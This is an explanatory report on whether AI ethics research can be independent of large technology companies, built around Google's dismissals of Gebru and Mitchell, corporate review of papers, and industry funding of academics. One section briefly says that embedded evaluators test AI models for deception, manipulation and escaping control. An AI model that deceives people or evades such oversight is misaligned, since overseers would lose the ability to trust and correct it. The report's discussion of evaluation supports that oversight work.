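# Can AI ethics research be independent of big technology companies? The debate after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

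## The Google dismissals and what "capture" and "independence" mean

AI ethics research covers the harms, biases and social effects of AI systems and ways to reduce them. The field's first regular workshop met in 2014, and by 2016 its only corporate sponsors were Google and Microsoft, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). Much of the work since then has come from employees of Big Tech (the large technology companies that build AI and fund research on it) or from academics with grants from those companies. Whether such research can be independent became a public dispute after Google ended the employment of both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021.

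### The two dismissals

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and set up the team in late 2017. It grew to about a dozen people. When Google hired Gebru from Microsoft in September 2018, it knew she had published research critical of large technology companies' products. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that IBM and Microsoft services for guessing the gender of faces in photographs were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women.

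In September 2020 Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The paper they went on to write with five others reviews earlier work and reports no new experiments. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, start from the growth of the models. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text; OpenAI's GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and 570 gigabytes. They argue that this growth has several costs:

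- Training uses a great deal of energy. They cite an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one training procedure, when an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year.
- Text collected from the web overrepresents younger people, richer countries and dominant opinions, and collections of this size are too large for anyone to document properly.
- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from other approaches to language.
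- Readers take fluent text to mean something, although on the authors' view the program only strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends weighing the costs before building a model and collecting only as much data as the builders can document. One academic who saw the submission told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

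Gebru submitted the paper on 7 October for Google's internal publication review, which employees' papers must pass before publication, and received approval the next day. In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, called her to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a list of objections that he was allowed to read to her but not send. By Gebru's recollection and notes, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. The list contained no specific edits. Gebru replied with six pages asking how she might revise the paper.

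On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future reviews. Otherwise she would leave after settling her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. The next day Kacholia rejected the terms and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the mailing-list message as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

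Gebru says that Google fired her, and told NPR (2020) that she "obviously didn't" resign. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company accepted "her decision to resign", and Google kept to that position. The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that she named conditions and offered to leave at a later date if Google refused them. Vice adds that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that under California law, a worker who offers to leave on a given date is considered fired if the employer ends the job immediately. "Dismissal" seems the better word, since Google chose the date and Gebru had asked for a later one.

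Dean gave his reasons for rejecting the paper in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full alongside Gebru's message to the mailing list in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had given one day's notice instead of the two weeks Google requires, had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback, and had ignored newer research on making models more energy-efficient and on reducing bias. The complaint about timing is weak. Vice reports that an analysis by Google Walkout for Real Change, an employees' group, found that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

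The complaint about missing research is harder to judge from outside. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft did mention efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Dean may still have been right about particular omissions, but authors normally fix omissions by revising, and Gebru had asked how to revise. Simonite reports that Google explained its secrecy by saying managers feared she would spread their comments around the company.

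The paper appeared in March 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue of the field, after the conference's reviewers accepted it. It carries four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note that an employer had required some of its seven authors to remove theirs. In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits all seven, including Mitchell and three other members of the Google team: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

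Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's exit and, according to Simonite's sources inside Google, wrote a script to retrieve notes of discriminatory incidents from her company email. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since a search for evidence of discrimination can also break security rules. On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings. Dean apologised for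 how the company had handled the matter and, NDTV reported, set out a plan to clarify how Google approves papers.

### How one paper became a dispute about a field

Google had hired leading critics of a technology it sells. The language model BERT helped to run its search engine, and search brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, according to Vice. Simonite notes that in chemicals or mining, independent experts are wary of researchers who study pollution on a company's payroll. Company researchers, however, were at the centre of AI ethics. Jobs elsewhere were fewer and worse paid, and few universities could match the companies' data and computing power. In a Guardian op-ed later in 2021, Gebru called for public money to fill that gap.

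Doubts about Google's researchers therefore extended to a good part of the literature. If a company can withdraw a paper without disclosing its reasons, readers of the papers it does release cannot tell what is missing. The remaining members of the Ethical AI team recognised this early and, in a letter to Google's management quoted by Fortune (2020), asked for structural changes "if the legitimacy of the field as a whole is to persevere". FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 grant from Google, although when he applied he had considered the team a strong example of what corporate researchers could do.

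Google's defenders could answer that this was one refusal against a long record of approvals. Dean wrote that the company had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, and Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI. Those numbers are evidence that Google did not routinely suppress critical work, but they are weaker evidence of how it treated papers that came close to its main business. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

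The worry is older than the dismissals. In September 2020, the month Gebru first wrote to Bender about language models, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla posted the preprint of *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares Big Tech's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

### Conflict of interest, capture and independence

People in this debate often use these words loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

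A conflict of interest is a situation in which a researcher's income or position could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. Journalists have them too. When NPR interviewed Gebru, the presenter told listeners that Google financially supports NPR. Disclosing this lets listeners take the conflict into account but doesn't remove it. A conflict also doesn't determine what a person will write. Five of the seven people who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper were receiving a Google salary while they drafted it.

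Capture means that a field's questions, findings or public voice come to serve the industry it studies, whether or not anyone intends it. The treatment of one researcher cannot establish that a field is captured. Evidence has to show a pattern across many researchers, for instance in the topics they take up or leave alone. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues for FAccT's 2026 meeting, uses the term "academic capture" for industry influence over the production of scientific knowledge. The paper also claims that industry funding "deliberately shapes scientific conclusions", but capture doesn't require intent, and unintended capture is at least as plausible. If companies hold most of the money and computing power, researchers may drift towards questions that companies like.

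Regulatory capture, unlike the capture of research, happens when an industry bends the public bodies meant to oversee it, for example by lobbying or hiring former officials. The two can reinforce each other, because research that favors the industry lends respectability to arguments for lighter rules, but a country could have one without the other. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Most of their evidence is about regulation, and they state that the study does not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their count does not show how far companies have captured research.

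"Ethics washing" means using ethics work as publicity, so that a company looks responsible without changing much. Even good research can be used this way. When Google presented BERT to journalists in October 2019, one of them asked whether it would learn sexist language. Dean replied that Google looked at such things in all its machine-learning launches, and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. The work was real, and it was also useful to Google at a product launch. Whether that was ethics washing depends on what Google changed in the product, which Dean did not say in his answer. Mitchell later appealed to Google's interest in looking responsible when she tried to save the Stochastic Parrots paper. She told executives that publishing it would support the claim that Google could police itself.

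Neither side in the Google dispute accused the other of fraud, which means inventing or falsifying data or results. Dean complained of omissions and Gebru of suppression. A captured field could consist entirely of honest papers if the inconvenient ones went unwritten or unpublished, so checking individual papers for errors would not reveal capture.

Researchers are independent if they can choose the question, get the evidence, publish the result and keep their livelihood without the consent of the company they study. This report uses these four conditions as its own working test of independence, which has no official standing. The test covers only who has the power to stop a piece of research, so a researcher can pass it and still be badly wrong or unfair to the company.

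### The test applied to Gebru's case

Gebru had a fair amount of freedom to choose her research question. Dean had encouraged her to consider the possible downsides of language models, and when she told him about the draft in October, he replied that he would learn from reading it. But this freedom depended on Google's permission, and nothing suggests that she could have insisted on the topic if Google had refused.

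Access to Google's internal evidence hardly mattered for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", because the paper drew on published literature. It would have mattered if Gebru had wanted to check the claim that Google had engineered its own systems to avoid the problems she described. Only Google could supply the details, and access was uneven even inside the company. When 40 employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of language models, nobody from her team was invited.

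The case fails the test most plainly on publication, because Google could order a retraction after approving the paper, and did. That year the company had also added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Even if Dean's scientific objections were sound, the case would still fail this part of the test, since the decision belonged to the company whose product the paper criticised. But the veto applied only to Google's employees. Bender and her doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major worked elsewhere, and the paper came out.

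Gebru's livelihood depended on Google's consent whether she resigned or was fired, but it is uncertain how far she lost it because of her research. Kacholia cited her message to the mailing list, and Gebru's own first tweet, which NDTV reproduced, gave the same cause: "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies." Simonite could not establish who had decided against the paper or why, and also records a theory that other responsible-AI teams at Google felt she was encroaching on their work. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used censorship to retaliate. The known facts fit that reading, but they also fit a quarrel between managers and an outspoken employee that the paper brought to a crisis. Mitchell's case is even weaker evidence that Google dismissed researchers for their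 research, because its stated reasons for firing her had nothing to do with a publication.

Bender, by contrast, had tenure. She spoke to MIT Technology Review under her own name about "the value of academic freedom", but asked the magazine not to name the co-authors who still worked at Google, for fear of repercussions.

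## Whether research inside a company can be independent

The general argument against in-house research (research by a company's own employees) starts from the difference between Bender's position and that of her co-authors at Google:

1. Employees need the company's approval to publish.
2. The company has a stake in what they find.
3. Employees who refuse to make changes can lose their jobs.
4. The published record is therefore a selection, tilted towards findings the company can live with.

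The first three points describe ordinary employment in many industries. The fourth doesn't necessarily follow, because a company could hold a veto and almost never use it. How biased the record is depends on how companies use their power, and most of the evidence on that comes from leaks.

### Approval and the "sensitive topics" review

Technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. A company may reasonably check that a paper doesn't reveal trade secrets. Google's standard review did this, and in 2020 the company added a further check.

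*Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, a Reuters investigation based on internal communications and interviews, revealed the new procedure in December 2020. Insurance Journal also ran the investigation as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three employees said the procedure began in June 2020. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics. These included face analysis, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, biases in Google's own services, systems that recommend content, self-driving vehicles, location data, the oil industry, religion, COVID-19, China, Iran and Israel. Because the consultation came before the research, it affected which questions researchers chose as well as what they published.

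Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light:

- **Recommendation systems.** Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added: "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges." A draft had mentioned YouTube and raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The authors removed all references to Google products, and the published version says that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".
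- **Translation.** Company reviewers asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The published paper says that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they corrected inaccurate translations.
- **Memorised text.** The authors had found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted material from their training text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, they removed a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law.

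The cases differ in seriousness. The paper on memorised text kept its main finding, which was unflattering to the industry, and lawyers could still work out the implications. The recommendation paper is the worst of the three cases because its message about the technology became more positive. By Reuters' account, a list of benefits replaced its warning about disinformation and polarisation. The manager's second sentence shows that this was not an order to conceal everything, but those two harms are surely among the "real challenges".

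Three papers is also a small number compared with the more than 200 on responsible AI that Google's researchers had published in the previous year, according to Dean. But Reuters could only find cases that someone was willing to disclose, so three is a minimum and a poor basis for estimating the rate. Mitchell, who was still at Google, told Reuters that blocking papers on grounds other than "high-quality peer review" would be "a serious problem of censorship".

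Dean said that month that Google was working on its review process because too many checks could become "cumbersome". The clearer approval rules he planned in February 2021 could spare authors the kind of surprise Gebru had, but Google would still decide which papers to approve.

### The employer's stake and the risk to jobs

A company with a stake in the findings may still act on bad news, because it wants to know early if its product is faulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that firms often find problems and fix them, or announce them and pay for a recall, but they expect concealment when no remedy would preserve the company's profits. Their examples are asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice lung disease in their own workers, and ExxonMobil, which made accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s, all of which kept their findings to themselves. These cases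 show what a company with a large enough stake may do, but they come from other industries and don't show what technology companies have done.

There is less evidence on whether critical researchers lose their jobs. Gebru's dismissal shows that an employee who resists an order to retract a paper can lose their job, though Google also cited her message to colleagues. Brown, in *Ex-Google researcher*, reports that Gebru made a broader claim in a 2021 conference talk, saying that "the moment you push a little hard, you're out", and that those who survive may not be touching anything the company finds very important. This is hard to test, because any critic who keeps their job can be counted as someone who hasn't pushed hard. A single dismissal might still lead colleagues to choose safer topics, but measuring that would require knowing which projects they considered and dropped.

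### What Meta kept back and what it published

Most of the leaked cases that Bak-Coleman and colleagues collect come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They concern social media and virtual reality more than AI, but the researchers are in the same position. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on the company's platforms, including Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. More recently, four Meta staff gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children who use its apps and virtual-reality devices. They say that Meta deleted and edited evidence, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to gather data on children's use of the devices, to avoid regulatory trouble. Meta says any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Privacy law does limit what companies may collect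 about children, but whichever explanation is right, evidence about whether the devices are safe is missing.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that technology companies "routinely detect harm and choose not to disclose their findings". The cases show that companies have done this, but not that they do it routinely, because people leak what alarms them and leaks can't establish how often companies withhold findings. They also count Gebru's case among their examples, although her paper contained no internal findings for Google to withhold.

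Companies can also skew the research record through their choice of which studies to publish. Meta has released studies reporting that Facebook helps people grieve, improves well-being, reduces inequality and brings voters to the polls. These findings may all be correct. In another paper, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed, and they doubt that the company succeeded at the first attempt. Their inference rests on the absence of published failures, but it is reasonable given how long Facebook has had a problem with hate speech.

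Their most specific evidence concerns statistical thresholds. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. A Meta study of well-being used a looser threshold of 0.1 for benefits. Studies by Meta researchers and others of the platform's effects on the 2020 US election used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. In one of them, votes for Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who withdrew from the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the study reported no significant effect, though 0.076 would have met the threshold in the well-being study.

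The correction is good practice, and the election study may simply have been done more carefully. A company that required stronger evidence of harms than of benefits would mislead readers without falsifying anything, but a few studies with different designs can't show that Meta chose its standards to mislead them.

### The case for insiders

Selective publication would do less damage if outsiders could run the studies themselves, but they mostly can't, because the companies hold the data. Critics see this as the root of the problem, but it is also the best argument for having researchers inside the companies. Until companies open their systems, researchers who refuse to work for them give up the chance to examine much of what matters. Insiders can also get a product changed before it harms anyone, whereas outside critics usually have to wait for its release.

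Company researchers have also produced tools that others use. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues at Google proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are free software for detecting bias.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people in industry who build AI systems or work on making them responsible. In the early studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised. It happened because individual advocates pushed for it or teams were reacting to a public scandal, and many participants did none. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated staff, regular testing procedures, and wider use of model cards and bias-detection software. In some companies, good documentation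 now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

However, more than 120 of the 161 papers in the same review report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often lack the training to use the tools, and in one study many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Because 106 of the papers used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, the review is good evidence that practices have spread but much weaker evidence that products do less harm.

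Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. They published its finding about low priority even though it is unwelcome to the industry, which counts against the view that in-house papers are bound to be propaganda. But the finding concerns companies in general, and a paper reporting the same thing about Microsoft alone would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

Working inside a company helps ethics researchers less if nobody there has to listen to them. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethics staff and procedures but they lose influence over decisions, for instance because a race with competitors leaves no time for them. This can happen without anyone suppressing a paper. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports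 of disputes. Such sources can suggest that ethics staff lost influence, but they seldom show who overruled whom. Frimpong's idea fits what the staff in Deng and colleagues' review describe.

In-house research can therefore be honest and useful but still fail the four-part test, because the employer pays the researchers and can block their questions, their access to evidence or the publication of their work. Arrangements between companies and outsiders are harder to classify.

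### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics sold software that screens job applicants by assessing their behaviour. In 2021 the FAccT conference published an audit of the software by Wilson and colleagues, "Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms". In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft treat the paper as a key example of conflicted research. Pymetrics funded the research team at Northeastern University and gave it access to source code and details of the model's design. The team agreed to limit its analysis to criteria the company had set. Four of the eight authors were Pymetrics employees, and the chief executive's name came last, a place computer scientists often reserve for the senior author.

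Young and colleagues object that by accepting company-funded research, a respected conference vouches for it to the public. They point to medicine, where sponsored trials can be rigorous and still favour the sponsor, because companies publish selectively or interpret results generously. They think disclosing who paid is not enough and want FAccT to develop other ways of managing conflicts of interest. They also think corporate involvement keeps the conference focused on technical questions and away from the people AI systems harm.

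There are good arguments in the auditors' defense. Pymetrics guarded its code closely, so without agreed terms there would probably have been no audit of the code at all. Wilson and colleagues called their method a "cooperative audit" and offered it as a way to examine "willing private companies", and the author list made it clear that company staff had taken part. The terms also do not show that the results were wrong. An honest answer to a narrow question is useful to an employer deciding whether to buy the software.

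The audit still does badly on the four-part test. Pymetrics set the limits of the question and controlled the evidence. Co-authors normally have to agree before a paper is published, so the company probably had a say over publication too. The audit does best on livelihood, because the academics had university positions, though Pymetrics funded the project. The audit was not independent, and "cooperative" was an accurate word for it. The companies most willing to invite this type of audit are also likely to be those that expect to pass, and better contracts can't fix that problem.

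### Outside evaluators with inside access

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators mostly study whether AI models deceive people or escape control, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gebru wrote about different harms, but the same question arises about who can stop a finding from being published.

Evaluators had asked for closer access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, even though some of the worst problems arise earlier, during development or while the company uses the model internally. Companies also have a reason to want evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety,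 because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and tell the public what they conclude.

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

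Two sets of METR reviews show that the terms changed a lot, and that a reader can infer little from the terms alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR had seen far more this time, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The difference is probably that the earlier reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so the company had less to protect. Deeper access gives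 evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but it can leave readers less able to check them.

However, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Google's researchers had no comparable right in 2020. METR also disagreed in part with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

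OpenAI's programme is more limited. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo is sending six people for four months and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

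Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. Voluntary access is also a weakness, because the company can narrow it, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms.

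Independence also depends on funding. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also written that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough that one client may not sway it, but the payment is still a conflict of interest.

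On the four-part test, METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger than Gebru's was at Google. Anthropic doesn't pay METR's staff and can't block their reports. METR's conclusions are therefore independent, but Anthropic decides what evidence METR sees and how much of it the public may read. The OpenAI assessors are also employed elsewhere, but the agreed scope of their work limits the questions they can pursue.

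### Whistleblower protection

Embedded evaluators are few, and most people who see a company's internal evidence will still be its employees. In the talk Brown reports, Gebru said she doesn't argue against working for Big Tech, but that researchers there need stronger whistleblower protection, along with better labour and anti-discrimination law. Without that protection, she argued, companies can suppress unfavourable findings. Haugen's disclosures show that the public can benefit when an employee takes the risk of speaking out.

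Such whistleblower protection would help most with the fourth condition of independence, livelihood, by making it unlawful to fire someone for exposing a hidden danger. But Google gave other reasons for Gebru's and Mitchell's exits, so a court would first have to decide whether those were the real reasons. Whistleblower laws also tend to cover illegal conduct or threats to public safety, and asking an author for a more positive tone usually doesn't involve either.

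Whistleblower protection would not give researchers a right to publish. A leak reveals only the documents that one employee could reach, often without the data or methods that other scientists would need to check them. And if lawyers have advised a team not to collect the data, as Meta's staff allege, employees have no findings to leak.

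## Company money in universities: the Grey Hoodie Project and its evidence

A professor with a company grant is freer than an in-house researcher, because the company doesn't employ the professor and normally can't block a paper. But the company chooses whom to fund, and a professor who hopes for another grant may keep that in mind. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) investigated how common this money is among AI ethics researchers and how it might affect their field. Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry programme to recruit friendly scientists.

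### Four aims of tobacco funding

In 1954, after magazine reports had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a fund for independent research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it was unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers usually controlled the money, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

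From the literature on tobacco, the brothers draw four aims that companies had in funding universities. They then look for a counterpart to each in technology:

- Companies wanted to appear socially responsible. Tobacco lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities the Council had supported. In technology, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's influence on society. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.
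- They wanted influence over universities' events and decisions. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its money from a conference at Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation.
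- They wanted to steer scientists' questions. The Council moved money away from the health effects of smoking and into the basic science of cancer. The brothers' counterpart is Google's instruction to its researchers to "strike a positive tone".
- They wanted to find sympathetic academics. Philip Morris looked for European scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Eric Schmidt of Google cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

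Some of these matches are loose. Imperial Tobacco punished a university, whereas the NeurIPS figures show only that people from the companies were there. Google gave the "positive tone" instruction to its own employees, and the brothers only suggest that companies may vet their university grants in a similar way. The Schmidt case is closer to what tobacco companies did, but it comes from the Campaign for Accountability, a group funded by Oracle, a company with an interest in hurting Google. Google dismissed the group's work for that reason. The brothers note the irony that Google was accepting that a funder's interests can affect research.

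Historians know what tobacco companies wanted because lawsuits forced the release of their internal documents, but nobody has comparable records for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore do not claim that Big Tech is deliberately trying to influence universities, "as we cannot prove this claim". They think company money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Mohamed said that companies aren't "evil per se" and simply follow the profit motive. They are less cautious in the paper's abstract, where they propose to explore how Big Tech "can actively distort the academic landscape to suit its needs". Most readers would take that as a statement about intent.

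### The faculty survey

The brothers' main evidence is a survey of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Using public web pages and CVs, they recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies. The list includes Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Uber, Element AI and OpenAI but omits others, such as Oracle and Netflix, whose inclusion could only have raised the totals. They also recorded past jobs at the listed companies, including internships and consulting, and company funding for doctoral or postdoctoral work. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if the professor had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

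| Professors | Direct funding from Big Tech at any time | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| All AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |

These figures exclude people with too little public information to classify, including 16 of the 49 ethics professors. The true share of ethics professors who had ever received direct funding could therefore be anywhere from 39 percent, if none of the 16 had, to 71 percent, if all of them had. Funded professors are probably overrepresented among those classified, because one line on a web page is enough to count someone as funded, while counting someone as unfunded takes a full CV. But some people counted as unfunded may have left an award off their CVs. Even 39 percent would mean that many of these professors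 had a past or present conflict of interest.

The survey doesn't suggest that companies single out ethics researchers for grants. The same share of ethics professors and AI professors had received direct funding, so the companies' interest in AI is enough to explain why both groups were funded more often than computer science professors as a whole. The brothers included the AI group because they foresaw this explanation. A larger share of ethics professors had at least one tie of any kind, 97 percent compared with 88, but in a group of 33 that gap is about three people.

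Abdalla and Abdalla write that 58 percent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but their data cover whole careers, so a professor who won one small award in 2009 and has relied on public grants ever since counts as funded. The 97 percent figure includes even weaker ties, such as a summer internship. Mohamed Abdalla has such a tie himself, having interned at Google in 2017, and one of his funders, the Vector Institute, gets about a third of its money from industry. He disclosed both connections, and neither kept him from writing the paper.

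Publishing one ethics paper in five years doesn't make someone an ethics specialist, either. The survey also covered only computer science departments at four elite universities, so it left out the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who write about AI and may depend less on company money.

The brothers also looked beyond computer science, at position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on the social or ethical effects of AI. Of the 17 they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech. This shows that people with company ties are prominent in the public discussion, but the sample is very small, and one author's old consulting job is enough for a paper to count as having a tie.

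VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* overstated the Grey Hoodie Project's findings when it reported that nearly 60 percent of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from major technology companies. That figure applies only to the AI and ethics professors whose funding the project could determine. The project confirmed direct funding for 77 of all 267 computer scientists, or 29 percent.

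None of this shows that the money changed anyone's findings. Testing that would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question, which the Grey Hoodie survey does not do. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries. In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite work showing that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and that reviews by scientists with soda industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. These results make it reasonable to suspect bias in AI ethics.

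Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. They found that industry papers paid at least as much attention to social impact as academic ones. Because they searched for particular words, their results can't show whether industry authors played down the harms. The study gives some support to the Grey Hoodie Project on disclosure. Between 15 and 20 percent of purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements, but only three papers in the whole collection contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

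### Is tobacco a fair comparison?

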